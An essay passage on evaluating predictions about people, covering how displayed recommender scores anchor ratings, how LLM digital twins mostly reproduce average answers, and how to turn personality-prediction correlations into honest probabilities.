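Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers and 300 of them choose to watch a new horror film. Of these, 240 like it, so the film's recorded approval rate is 80%. If the other 700 had watched it, only 280 of them, or 40%, would have liked it. The service now recommends the film to those 700 with an 80% match. That figure is consistent with the ratings in its database, but it is twice as high as it should be for these subscribers.

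Random assignment can reveal the size of this bias. Benjamin Marlin and colleagues had 5,400 users of Yahoo's music service rate ten randomly chosen songs, and low ratings were far more common than among songs the users had chosen to rate. This is harder to do with films, because a film takes two hours and few people will watch one picked at random. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) provides evidence that is easier to collect. It records what users of MovieLens, a film-rating site that many researchers use, expect of films they haven't seen. If the people who skipped the horror film had much lower expectations than those who watched it, a developer should hesitate to apply the watchers' 80% to everyone. Expectations can be wrong, though, so they can help locate weak data but can't establish what the skippers would have thought of the film.

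Many services now rely less on ratings than on behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and shares, which is far more plentiful because every visitor clicks and few leave a rating. But a click only shows that something caught a person's attention, and they may regret clicking seconds later. A system trained to predict clicks can become very good at it while its on-screen claims about what people will "like" become less accurate.

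In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues examined the difference between what Twitter users engage with and what they say they value. They asked each of about 800 users about the tweets that the site's engagement-based algorithm had selected for them and about the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained more angry and hostile political tweets, and it made users feel worse about their political opponents. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what they valued in general but a poor one for politics. A probability based on clicks could look sound on average and still be misleading for the subjects that people feel most strongly about.

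What people say they value has its own bias. Carlos Gomez-Uribe, then a Netflix executive, told *Wired* in 2013 that many customers reported often watching foreign films and documentaries, but didn't watch them very much in practice. Some of them were probably describing the viewers they would like to be. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger but also tended to show people more tweets from their own political side. Neither stated preferences nor viewing data give direct access to what someone wants. Viewing data can test a claim that someone will watch a film, but not a claim that she will enjoy it.

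### When the number changes the answer

So far, the viewer's answer has varied for reasons unrelated to the prediction, which makes a system look worse than it is. If she sees the prediction before she answers, the system can look better than it is.

For the 2003 experiment with altered film predictions in *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues chose films that participants had already rated and set the false predictions one star above or below those ratings. People were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction, so inconsistency alone does not explain the shift in ratings. But participants were recalling films from months or years before, and a hint might sway a faint memory more easily than a fresh opinion.

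Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, collected ratings that didn't rely on memory. In their first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it immediately afterwards. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 4.5 stars, and told others that it had predicted 1.5. Both numbers were invented. People who saw the high number before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low number and 3.22 for a group that saw no number.

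Some participants saw the number only after the episode ended, and it shifted their ratings about as much, to 3.43 in the high group and 2.88 in the low group. The number could not have changed how much they laughed, so it probably changed how they translated the experience into a star rating. When other participants read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative, the gap between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars, too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to treat the number as evidence and give it less weight when they have reason to doubt it.

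The second study used a working recommender system and 197 new participants. For each person, the system picked a show they hadn't seen, and the researchers displayed its real prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. The raised predictions again produced higher ratings than the lowered ones, by about half a star. In the third study, 61 people read jokes with predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. On average, ratings moved 0.35 stars for every star added to or subtracted from the prediction. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the journal article that followed in 2013, describes the effect as continuous and linear, so a small exaggeration has a small effect, and there is no threshold below which it is harmless.

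These results all concern false predictions. The evidence is mixed on whether an honest system's predictions also influence people's ratings. In the second study, people who saw the system's real prediction gave almost the same average rating as people who saw none, and the predictions were no more accurate for them. In the joke study, the averages and spreads that Adomavicius and colleagues report work out to a typical error of 1.07 stars when people saw no prediction and 0.99 when they saw the real one. That is an improvement of about 7.5%, compared with the 10% for which Netflix offered a million dollars, even though the algorithm was the same in both cases.

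The joke result needs some caution because the jokes without predictions came at the end, when people may have been tired, and only about half the participants rated any of them. The improvement is also much smaller than it would be if every rating moved a third of the way towards the displayed number, so the pull must be more complicated than a uniform shift. Still, any pull towards a displayed prediction makes the test less reliable, because the test counts agreement with the prediction as success.

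A number can also change what people do. In July 2014 Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, revealed that the company had shown some users false match percentages. The site calculates these from each person's answers to questions about themselves and what they want. It showed some pairs with a true score of 30% a score of 90% instead. Among 30% pairs who saw their true score, about 10% of first messages led to a conversation of at least four messages. Among those who saw 90%, about 17% did. For pairs with a true score of 90%, the rate was about 20% when they saw that score and 16% when they saw 30%.

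By these figures, the displayed number mattered about as much as the real one. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards. Rudder published no group sizes or margins of error, so the exact percentages may not mean much, and exchanging four messages doesn't show that two people would be happy together. But the experiment shows how displaying a match score could create the evidence that seems to confirm it. If OkCupid had displayed 90% to everyone and checked only whether people talked more than before, it would have found that they did.

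### Hide the number from a random share of people

Suppose 1,000 people are about to watch a film, and 700 of them would say they liked it if they saw no prediction. The service shows all of them "80% match". Some take this as a sign that the film is good and judge it more generously, so 800 say they liked it. The service looks perfectly calibrated in its own records, with a Brier score of 0.16, and nobody could tell from those records that it overestimated by ten percentage points how many people would have said they liked the film without the prediction.

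Now suppose the service hides the number from 200 of the 1,000 people, chosen at random, but still records the 80% it would have shown them. Of the 800 who see the number, 640 (80%) like the film. Of the 200 who don't see it, 140 (70%) like the film, so the prediction was too high for this group, and its Brier score is 0.22. Because the split was random, the ten-point difference estimates how much seeing the number changed people's answers. With groups of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points either way, so the service would want to pool many films before trusting the exact figure.

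The example assumes that seeing the number raises the share of people who say they liked the film from 70% all the way to 80%. If it raised the share only a third of the way, in line with the joke study, about 73% would say they liked it. The service would then measure an error of about seven points when the true error was ten, and a developer who corrected only the measured error would leave the service overconfident.

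For a viewer who wants to know whether the film suits her taste, 70% was a better answer than the original 80%, because the hidden group's ratings measure that. The 80% figure did correctly predict what people would say after seeing "80% match", but displaying it partly caused the agreement, and a different figure would have produced a different result.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found it very problematic to let everyone see the number and correct the ratings afterwards, most likely because the number's effect differs between people and between items. In the joke study, some participants followed the displayed numbers closely and a few moved slightly against them, so a standard correction would be wrong for many of them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphics bias people's ratings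 less than numbers do, but no design they tried removed the bias entirely.

The service has to hide the number before the film as well as on the rating screen, because seeing it beforehand pulled people's ratings toward it just as much as seeing it afterwards. It also has to keep everything else the same. If it moves the film down the page for the group that doesn't see the number, that group also loses the recommendation implied by the film's position. And the service has to assign people to that group at random, since viewers who choose to switch match scores off may be more independent-minded than the rest.

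The number may also affect who watches, which is a harder problem. In a field experiment on MovieLens, recommendations increased viewing of the films they promoted. If "80% match" persuades doubtful people to try a film, the viewers who saw the number will include more doubters than the viewers who didn't, so the two groups will no longer be comparable. Adomavicius and colleagues avoided this in the laboratory by having every participant watch. A service could pay a small panel to watch the film and hide the number from half of them.

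The chatbot's estimate of a partner's anger can also affect her answer, even though she never sees it, because the user may act on it. A man who reads "70% likely that she is angry" may come home defensive and ask what is wrong so many times that he makes her angry. Another man may apologise so well that an angry partner says the next day that she was never cross. To test whether the 70% was right before the user acted on it, developers need volunteer couples for whom the system records its estimate without showing it to either partner.

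## Test whether the system knows the person or only the average

Hiding a prediction stops it from influencing the person's answer, but the prediction may still be right only because it fits most people. A system that predicts that a man would rather be healthy than ill will be right about nearly every man, even if it has learned nothing about him in particular. By contrast, the winning Netflix program predicted people's ratings more accurately than each film's average did. Most questions about inner states don't have 100 million past answers to learn from, so some developers build digital twins from what each person has told them. Twins are a good test case because companies sell them as stand-ins for particular people.

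The most encouraging result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their childhoods, work, money, families and hopes. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers from their interview. In the first version of the paper, its predictions matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

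### How far the typical answer gets

The 85% figure may not mean that the twins captured 85% of what there was to know about each person. A 2026 revision of the paper, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, includes the figures needed to check this. The last column of the table divides each score by the retest score, the same calculation that produced the 85%.

| Prediction | Answers matched | Relative to retest |
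|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A predictor that predicts the most common answer for everyone scores 75% in the last column without any information about individuals. Giving the model a person's age, sex, race, party and political ideology adds about one point.

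The score from always guessing the most common answer is a fairer baseline. The retest score is 20.2 points higher. The interview twins closed half of that gap and the combined twins two-thirds, so both had learned something about individuals, though less than a reader might infer from the 87% and 92% figures.

The retest score is also lower than the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a question nine times in ten and a different one the tenth time. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a predictor that knew her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. The Bellcore researchers took a square root to correct for this. A twin that matched 79.5% of answers could therefore still improve.

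Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. They then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, covering matters such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article.

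The accuracy measure is one minus the average gap between the twin's prediction and the person's answer, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation within a question |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
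| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers get 63% on this measure, so "75% accurate" is much less impressive than it sounds. Predictions from the full record, which contained hundreds of answers, beat predictions from 14 demographic facts by a margin small enough to be chance. The correlations improved more, because they measure whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

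A correlation can mislead too if researchers calculate it across questions instead of across people. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to give away. Twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.56 between each person's five choices and their twin's. Most of that correlation came from predicting which games lead everyone to choose larger amounts. Within a single game, the correlation between these twins' choices and people's choices averaged only 0.04. The interview twins scored lower on the first measure, at 0.48, and slightly higher on the second, at 0.11.

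### Taking one answer apart

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of a person's answer a twin could have predicted and how much it did predict. Their method starts with the item mean, the average human answer to a question. The rest of a person's answer is her deviation from that mean, and part of that deviation will recur if someone asks her the same question next month.

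The table applies the idea to a viewer called Nora, with invented ratings from 0 to 10. The numbers in each row add up to the rating she gives.

| Kind of film | Average viewer | Nora's habit of rating high | Her taste for this kind | Noise on the day | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 4 | +1 | +3 | +1 | 9 |
| Musical | 6 | +1 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Documentary | 7 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 7 |

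A system that gives the average viewer's rating as its prediction for Nora will be off by 5, 2 and 0 points. The average error is 2.3 points on a ten-point scale, or 77% accuracy by the measure in Peng's study, even though the system has detected neither her love of horror nor her dislike of musicals. If she rates the same films next month, the noise will change but the first three columns will stay the same.

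In symbols, the answer $z$ of person $p$ to question $i$ is

$$z_{pi} = m_i + a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

where $m_i$ is the item mean, $a_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, $b_{pi}$ is her stable view on this particular question, and $e_{pi}$ is noise. A system has to predict $a_p$ and $b_{pi}$ to show that it knows the person.

To estimate these parts, Ahn and colleagues needed people who had answered the same questions twice. They used Twin-2K-500, the public dataset that supplied the people and records for Peng's twins. Each of its 2,058 participants had answered 37 of the 49 suitable questions on two occasions, typically about four weeks apart. (No one answered all 49 because some belonged to experiments with several versions.) After subtracting the item means, the researchers found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8% was noise. The stable share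 is the retest ceiling for these questions.

They then subtracted the same item means from the predictions of a twin based on GPT-4.1-mini and measured how closely the two sets of deviations moved together:

$$R^2 = \text{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi} - m_i,\; \hat{z}_{pi} - m_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{z}_{pi}$ is the twin's prediction. A system that gives everyone the same answer to a question gets no credit for that answer, because the item mean already accounts for whatever it got right. The twin scored 5.28%, about 9% of the ceiling.

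Most of what the twin missed was specific to the question. General tendencies, like Nora's habit of rating high, made up only 6.4 of the 61.2 points, and stable views on particular questions made up the other 54.8. The twin recovered about a third of the general tendencies and a tenth of the question-specific views. People's own earlier answers, which the model never received, recovered 58% of the question-specific views. They didn't recover the rest because earlier answers are noisy too.

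The item mean is also a strong baseline for ordinary accuracy. Ahn and colleagues compared it with language models on four datasets, including Peng's studies, an American election survey and a collection of social science experiments. They calculated each person's item mean from other people's answers, so her own answer could not affect the prediction. The item mean was more accurate than the language model every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Twin-2K-500 had reported that its twins were 88% as accurate as a retest. On the same dataset, the item mean alone reached 93%.

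The twins' predictions did contain some information about individuals, however, though very little. In Peng's studies, the best twins explained 4.44% of the variance in deviations. When the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the figure never rose above 0.036% in 10,000 attempts.

### What richer data and newer models added

In Peng's studies, giving a twin more information about a person raised the share of variance explained from 0.10% with no personal information to 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. The extra answers in the full record roughly doubled the share, but left it far below any plausible ceiling.

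Changing the model did not help in that dataset. Twins based on GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, below the older GPT-4.1. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined how many human participants a twin could save researchers from recruiting, and reached a similar conclusion. Twins could reproduce the average effects of experiments while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to question.

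Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on participants' earlier answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread in real people's answers, but the question-specific views it recovered accounted for 1.7% of the variance, down from 4.3%. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning a smaller model cut this share from 5.7% to 0.5%. A developer who checked only whether the twins' answers were as varied as people's would have approved of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, even though it had mostly assigned the variety to the wrong people.

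Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, an older statistical method, to the same records. It gives each fact about a person a weight and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. The regression explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in Peng's studies, two to three times as much as the language models.

The comparison was deliberately unequal, because the regression could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. It might find, for instance, that cautious people tend to dislike a particular insurance offer, and use that pattern to predict a new cautious person's answer. The language model had to guess such patterns from its general knowledge. The regression's score shows that the records contained useful information the language model missed. It also suggests that a developer may improve predictions more by asking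 a few hundred other people the question than by asking the individual a few hundred more questions.

The twin's performance varied greatly by topic. On ten questions about participants' own support for policies, it recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific views. On 29 questions unconnected with those policies, it recovered less than 1%, even though people's views there were nearly as stable. The records included party and political ideology, which are obviously relevant to policy, but much less that would help with the other questions. An average over all 49 questions therefore understates how well the twin did on policy and overstates how well it did on most other questions.

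### Where the twins did better

The revised results from Park and colleagues are the best evidence that twins can predict how individuals differ. Within a single survey question with ordered answers, the combined twins' predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.64, compared with 0.76 for people's own answers when retested. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 0.76 and 0.88. These figures estimate the correlation between the opinions behind people's coarse answers, so they are higher than ordinary correlations, but that alone can't explain the gap between 0.64 and Peng's 0.20.

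The researchers also compared each twin with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Twins with only demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. The combined twins agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

In this study, switching from GPT-4o to the newer Claude Opus 5.5 raised the combined twins' accuracy from 68.3% to 72.8%. Fine-tuning raised a smaller open model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. When the researchers gave that same model only demographic facts, it reached just 62.2% even with fine-tuning, so nearly all of its advantage came from what people had told the researchers about themselves.

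One likely reason for the better results is that the questions were more closely related to the data about each person. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimated that the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The combined twins also received the person's answers to the rest of the survey, and someone's views on one social issue are a good predictor of her views on another. Peng's participants took part in new studies on subjects that their records often didn't cover.

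The money games support this explanation. They involved the same people, the same two-hour interviews about their lives and the same model, but the interviews did little to help the model predict how generous each person would be with real money. The combined twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Within each game, the twins' choices correlated with people's at 0.11, while people's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44.

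The fine-tuned models' results differ partly because their training data differed. Park and colleagues trained their model on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict, an advantage Ahn's ridge regression also had. Peng's fine-tuned model was not trained on such answers, and the training of the small Twin-2K-500 model is poorly documented. Other people's answers are so useful that a language model may not be necessary. Park's team also trained a conventional program, which combines many small decision trees, on people's other survey answers and demographic facts. It reached 72.6%, level with the combined twins. With only 200 people's answers to each target question, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins.

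Park and two co-authors later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data before founding it but revised the analysis afterwards, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, the paper plainly reports the poor results for the money games, which counts in its favour.

### Shared preferences in a study of whole lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, May 2026) seems at first to show that a language model can know people better than they know each other. The researchers gave about 3,000 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. One story followed a folk musician who toured with her brothers, collected cowboy boots, never married and died of meningitis. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death. They then gave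 GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. They had not yet published the human results, so the model could not have memorised them.

Two people who read the same pair of stories chose the same life about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another reader's choice did.

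But a stranger's answer reflects her own tastes and inconsistency, and a good guess at the majority view avoids both. To separate the two, Abdel Haq and colleagues showed some participants the same pair again four weeks later. People repeated their choice 74% of the time, which implies that they answered as if at random in about 30% of cases. With that noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred the more popular life in a pair. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, with a wide margin of error.

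By the same estimates, a predictor that always chose the more popular life would match about 71% of people's actual choices. One given each person's true preference would match about 85%, and its only errors would come from people answering randomly. GPT-5.4 matched 66% to 68%, below even the first predictor's rate, so knowledge of shared preferences is enough to account for its success. In the main experiment, it could use only that knowledge, because the researchers told it nothing about the person whose choice it was predicting.

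Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and the importance of a long life. With these details, the correlation between the model's choices and people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The details changed many of the model's choices but brought them no closer overall to those of the people it was supposed to represent. The researchers say that revealing the preferences of specific individuals is beyond what they can establish.

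The study is still good evidence that a language model can estimate what most people want, even on questions with no published answers. A careful system could use these estimates to tell someone which of two lives most Americans would prefer, but these estimates alone would not justify more confidence about that person's preference than the size of the majority allows.

### Three checks for a developer

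To test whether a system's predictions reflect the individual or only the average, a developer needs a group of people who have all answered the same questions without seeing those predictions. Three calculations on their answers are enough for a preliminary judgment.

One test is whether the system's prediction of each person's answer is closer to what she said than the item mean, which is the average of everyone else's answers to that question. If the system states probabilities, the baseline is instead the base rate among the other people, and the two are compared by Brier score. A useful addition is a version of the system that receives only demographic facts, because a system can beat the overall average by relying on stereotypes.

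A system's predictions may contain information about individuals even if they are less accurate than the item mean. Suppose a system ranks a hundred people perfectly by how much they enjoy horror films but predicts 20 points too high for all of them. It could easily do worse than the item mean, but subtracting 20 from every prediction would make it excellent. Language models often get the average wrong. In Peng's studies, the error in the twins' average answer was about as large as the error from asking only ten people. Some answers from real people can correct such a shift, but as Wang and colleagues point out, they can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

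One test is to randomly reassign the predictions for each question to other people, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. If the score hardly changes, it did not depend on who each prediction was for.

The two systems predicted whether viewers enjoyed a film, and 80 in every 100 did. The first gave everyone 80% and had a Brier score of 0.16, which doesn't change when its predictions are shuffled among viewers. The second gave 95% to 80 viewers and 20% to the other 20, and scored 0.07. After shuffling, its score averages about 0.25, because it now gives confident predictions to the wrong people. This rise shows that its predictions were matched to particular viewers. A stricter version swaps predictions only between people of the same age, sex and political party, which shows whether the predictions reflect anything about a person beyond her demographic group.

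**The developer should report the correlation between predictions and answers within each question**, calculated across people and then averaged over the questions. A shuffle with enough people can detect even a trace of personal knowledge, and the correlation measures how much there is. Its square is the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. If the developer has asked some of the questions twice, the correlation between the two sets of answers is the maximum possible share. For example, with a prediction correlation of 0.20 and a retest correlation of 0.61, the system accounts for 4% of the variation out of a possible 61%.

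The developer should run all three checks separately for each kind of question the system will face, because a chatbot that can predict a woman's politics may not be able to tell whether she is angry. Park's twins would pass on social attitudes but fail on generosity with money, even though they drew on the same interviews for both.

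## Turn a personality prediction into an honest probability

A developer can use a correlation to judge how well a system predicts individuals' traits, but it is little help to a woman who has just read on a screen that she is an extravert and wants to know how likely that is to be true. Personality research is a good place to work out that probability because researchers usually report correlations and check predictions against the same standard, people's own answers to a questionnaire. Most of the questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

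### Predictions from Facebook Likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted personality from Facebook Likes. Their 58,466 American volunteers averaged 170 Likes each. The researchers condensed the Likes into 100 broad patterns and used a regression to predict each trait from them. The predictions correlated with scores on a 20-question personality test at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or less for the other three traits.

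Two years later Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a program with human judges in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Their 86,220 volunteers had taken a 100-question test. The program's predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' self-reports at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), the program needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The researchers wrote that artificial intelligence could come to know us better than our closest companions do.

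A psychologist who had reviewed the paper before publication was less impressed. In *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, a post on the site of the test publisher Hogan Assessments, the reviewer pointed out that the friends' and the program's judgments largely reflected different information. Each still correlated with the self-reports, at about 0.4, after the researchers controlled for the other.

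### From a correlation to a chance

Suppose the program's prediction for Anna's extraversion is one standard deviation above average, which is higher than its prediction for about 84% of people. If predictions and questionnaire scores follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution), we can work out the chance that Anna's questionnaire score is above average.

If predictions and scores are both put on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Anna's prediction is 1, but the best estimate of her score is 1 multiplied by the correlation, or 0.56. The estimate is lower because high predictions are partly luck. For example, Anna may have Liked a nightclub's page because her cousin works there. People with predictions as high as hers score closer to the middle on average.

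Those people's scores form a bell curve centred on 0.56, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation. Here that is about 0.83. Without the Likes it would be 1, so the Likes narrow the spread of plausible scores by only 17%.

An average score, 0, lies 0.56 below the centre of Anna's curve. Dividing by 0.83 gives 0.68 standard deviations, and about 75% of any bell curve lies above a point that far below its centre. Anna therefore has a 75% chance of scoring above average. In symbols,

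$$P(\text{above average}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies above a point $z$ standard deviations below its centre. For someone whose prediction is two standard deviations above average, we double the fraction in the brackets, which gives 91%. For someone whose prediction is exactly average, the answer is 50% however good the program is.

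| Correlation | Chance of an above-average score, if the prediction is one standard deviation up | People whom the system puts on the correct side of average | People for whom it can be at least 80% sure of the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 58% | 56% | under 0.01% |
| 0.30 | 62% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 0.50 | 72% | 67% | 14% |
| 0.56 | 75% | 69% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 86% | 68% |

By the same arithmetic, the friends, with a correlation of 0.49, would put 66% of people on the correct side of average. The program would place only about three more people in every hundred correctly.

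Hogan Assessments gives higher figures, 74.5% for the friends and 78% for the program. These match the results of a popular shortcut that adds half the correlation to 50%. But Gardner and Neufeld, in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, point out that the shortcut applies to correlations between two yes-or-no measures. They calculate that for bell-shaped scores, predictions based on a correlation of 0.50, which psychologists consider large, still put a third of people in the wrong half.

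### Ten thousand people and one

Suppose an advertiser finds 10,000 people with the same prediction as Anna. About 7,500 of them will be above average in extraversion, compared with about 5,000 in a random sample of the same size. Their average score will be very close to 0.56, because the people who are more outgoing than predicted balance those who are less outgoing. The advertiser makes money without knowing which 2,500 people the program got wrong.

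There is a 95% chance that Anna's score lies between the 14th and 99th percentiles. She is therefore unlikely to be among the most withdrawn people, but we can conclude little else from the program's prediction.

Even tiny correlations can matter in large groups, though they reveal little about any one person. In *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, Mõttus (2022) uses the example of conscientiousness and physical health, which have a correlation of about 0.05. If the link were causal, a programme that raised conscientiousness from low to medium in 100,000 people could lift nearly 2,000 of them out of the least healthy third of the population. But a person with low conscientiousness has a 35.3% chance of being in that third, compared with 33.3% for the population as a whole. A health department might reasonably pay for the programme, but telling one of those people that her personality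 puts her health at risk would be close to meaningless.

Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, called a correlation of 0.5 useless for individuals because it lets us say with 95% confidence whether someone is above or below average for fewer than five people in 1,000. I think that standard is too strict for a personality quiz. A 75% chance is useful when a mistake would do little harm, and a system can state it honestly. Telling someone "you are an extravert" instead hides the uncertainty.

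### Predictions from text

Language models can estimate traits from a person's writing without training for the task, but most of their correlations are lower than those from Likes. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Peters and Matz gave Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and obtained correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) found correlations of 0.24 to 0.29 using GPT-4o on more than 2,300 essays by psychology students. Older methods that use digital traces did slightly better, averaging 0.29 to 0.40 in a meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. With correlations between 0.24 and 0.33, a prediction one standard deviation above average means a 60% to 64% chance of an above-average score.

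Some recent papers report average error instead, which can make a model look better than it is. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the posts of 125 Facebook users and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as each user would. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's openness scores were off by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for random draws from a large population's scores. This improvement doesn't show that GPT-4 learned anything from the posts, because two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 when they received no posts. Their default answers happened to suit this group.

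The average also hid how much worse GPT-4 did on less open users. It missed by about 1.1 points for the quarter with the lowest openness and by about 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Half of the users in the study scored 4.25 or more out of 5, so a model that rated nearly everyone as very open would produce much the same pattern. The posts did reduce GPT-4's average error on agreeableness from 0.69 to 0.60, and they helped with disagreeable users as well as typical ones. But when the researchers gave GPT-4 the longest collections of posts a piece at a time, the added text sometimes reduced its errors, sometimes increased them and sometimes made no difference.

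Di Cursi and colleagues tested older models on one small dataset. They left out correlations, arguing that these can look low when people's scores are close together. Close scores do have that effect, but they also make it harder to say anything about one person. Without correlations, nobody can convert the results into the probability that a particular user is above average.

Newer models have a similar weakness. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports that answers from models including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus clustered too closely around the average. The digital twins predicted Big Five answers best when given information related to personality. A selection of relevant facts worked nearly as well as a person's whole record, while demographic facts alone worked badly.

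Some clustering is correct, though. If a system's predictions correlate with people's scores at 0.3, its best guesses should be only 30% as spread out as the scores, and its errors will be largest for people with unusual scores. This clustering reflects how little information the system has, so a developer can't fix it by spreading the predictions out. When Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers to have the same distribution as people's answers, the correlations fell.

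The best recent result comes from training a model on the task. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 518 people, who spoke about 3,000 words each on average. GPT-5 mini did poorly when the researchers simply asked it for trait scores. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews, the better of two runs reached correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the rest. By the formula, with a correlation of 0.72, a person whose predicted conscientiousness is one standard deviation above average has an 85% chance of actually being above average.

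That would be a big improvement on Likes, but the test group contained only about 104 people. Given sampling error alone, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.61 to 0.80, which corresponds to a chance of 78% to 91%. That range doesn't account for the choice of the better run. The interviewees also came from five projects, which asked different questions and whose participants included firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis. If firefighters are more conscientious than students, part of a model's correlation can come from recognising who is a firefighter. A developer who wants to compare one firefighter with another should use the correlation among firefighters.

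Group-level results can look even more impressive. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them fill in nine other psychological questionnaires as those people. The relationships between questionnaires in the models' answers closely matched the human ones, with an $R^2$ above 0.88. This is good evidence that the models have learned which traits go together. But a model can reproduce the pattern that anxious people tend to sleep badly without being able to predict whether a particular anxious person slept badly, so the 0.88 can't go into the formula for Anna.

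### What chatbot profiles claim

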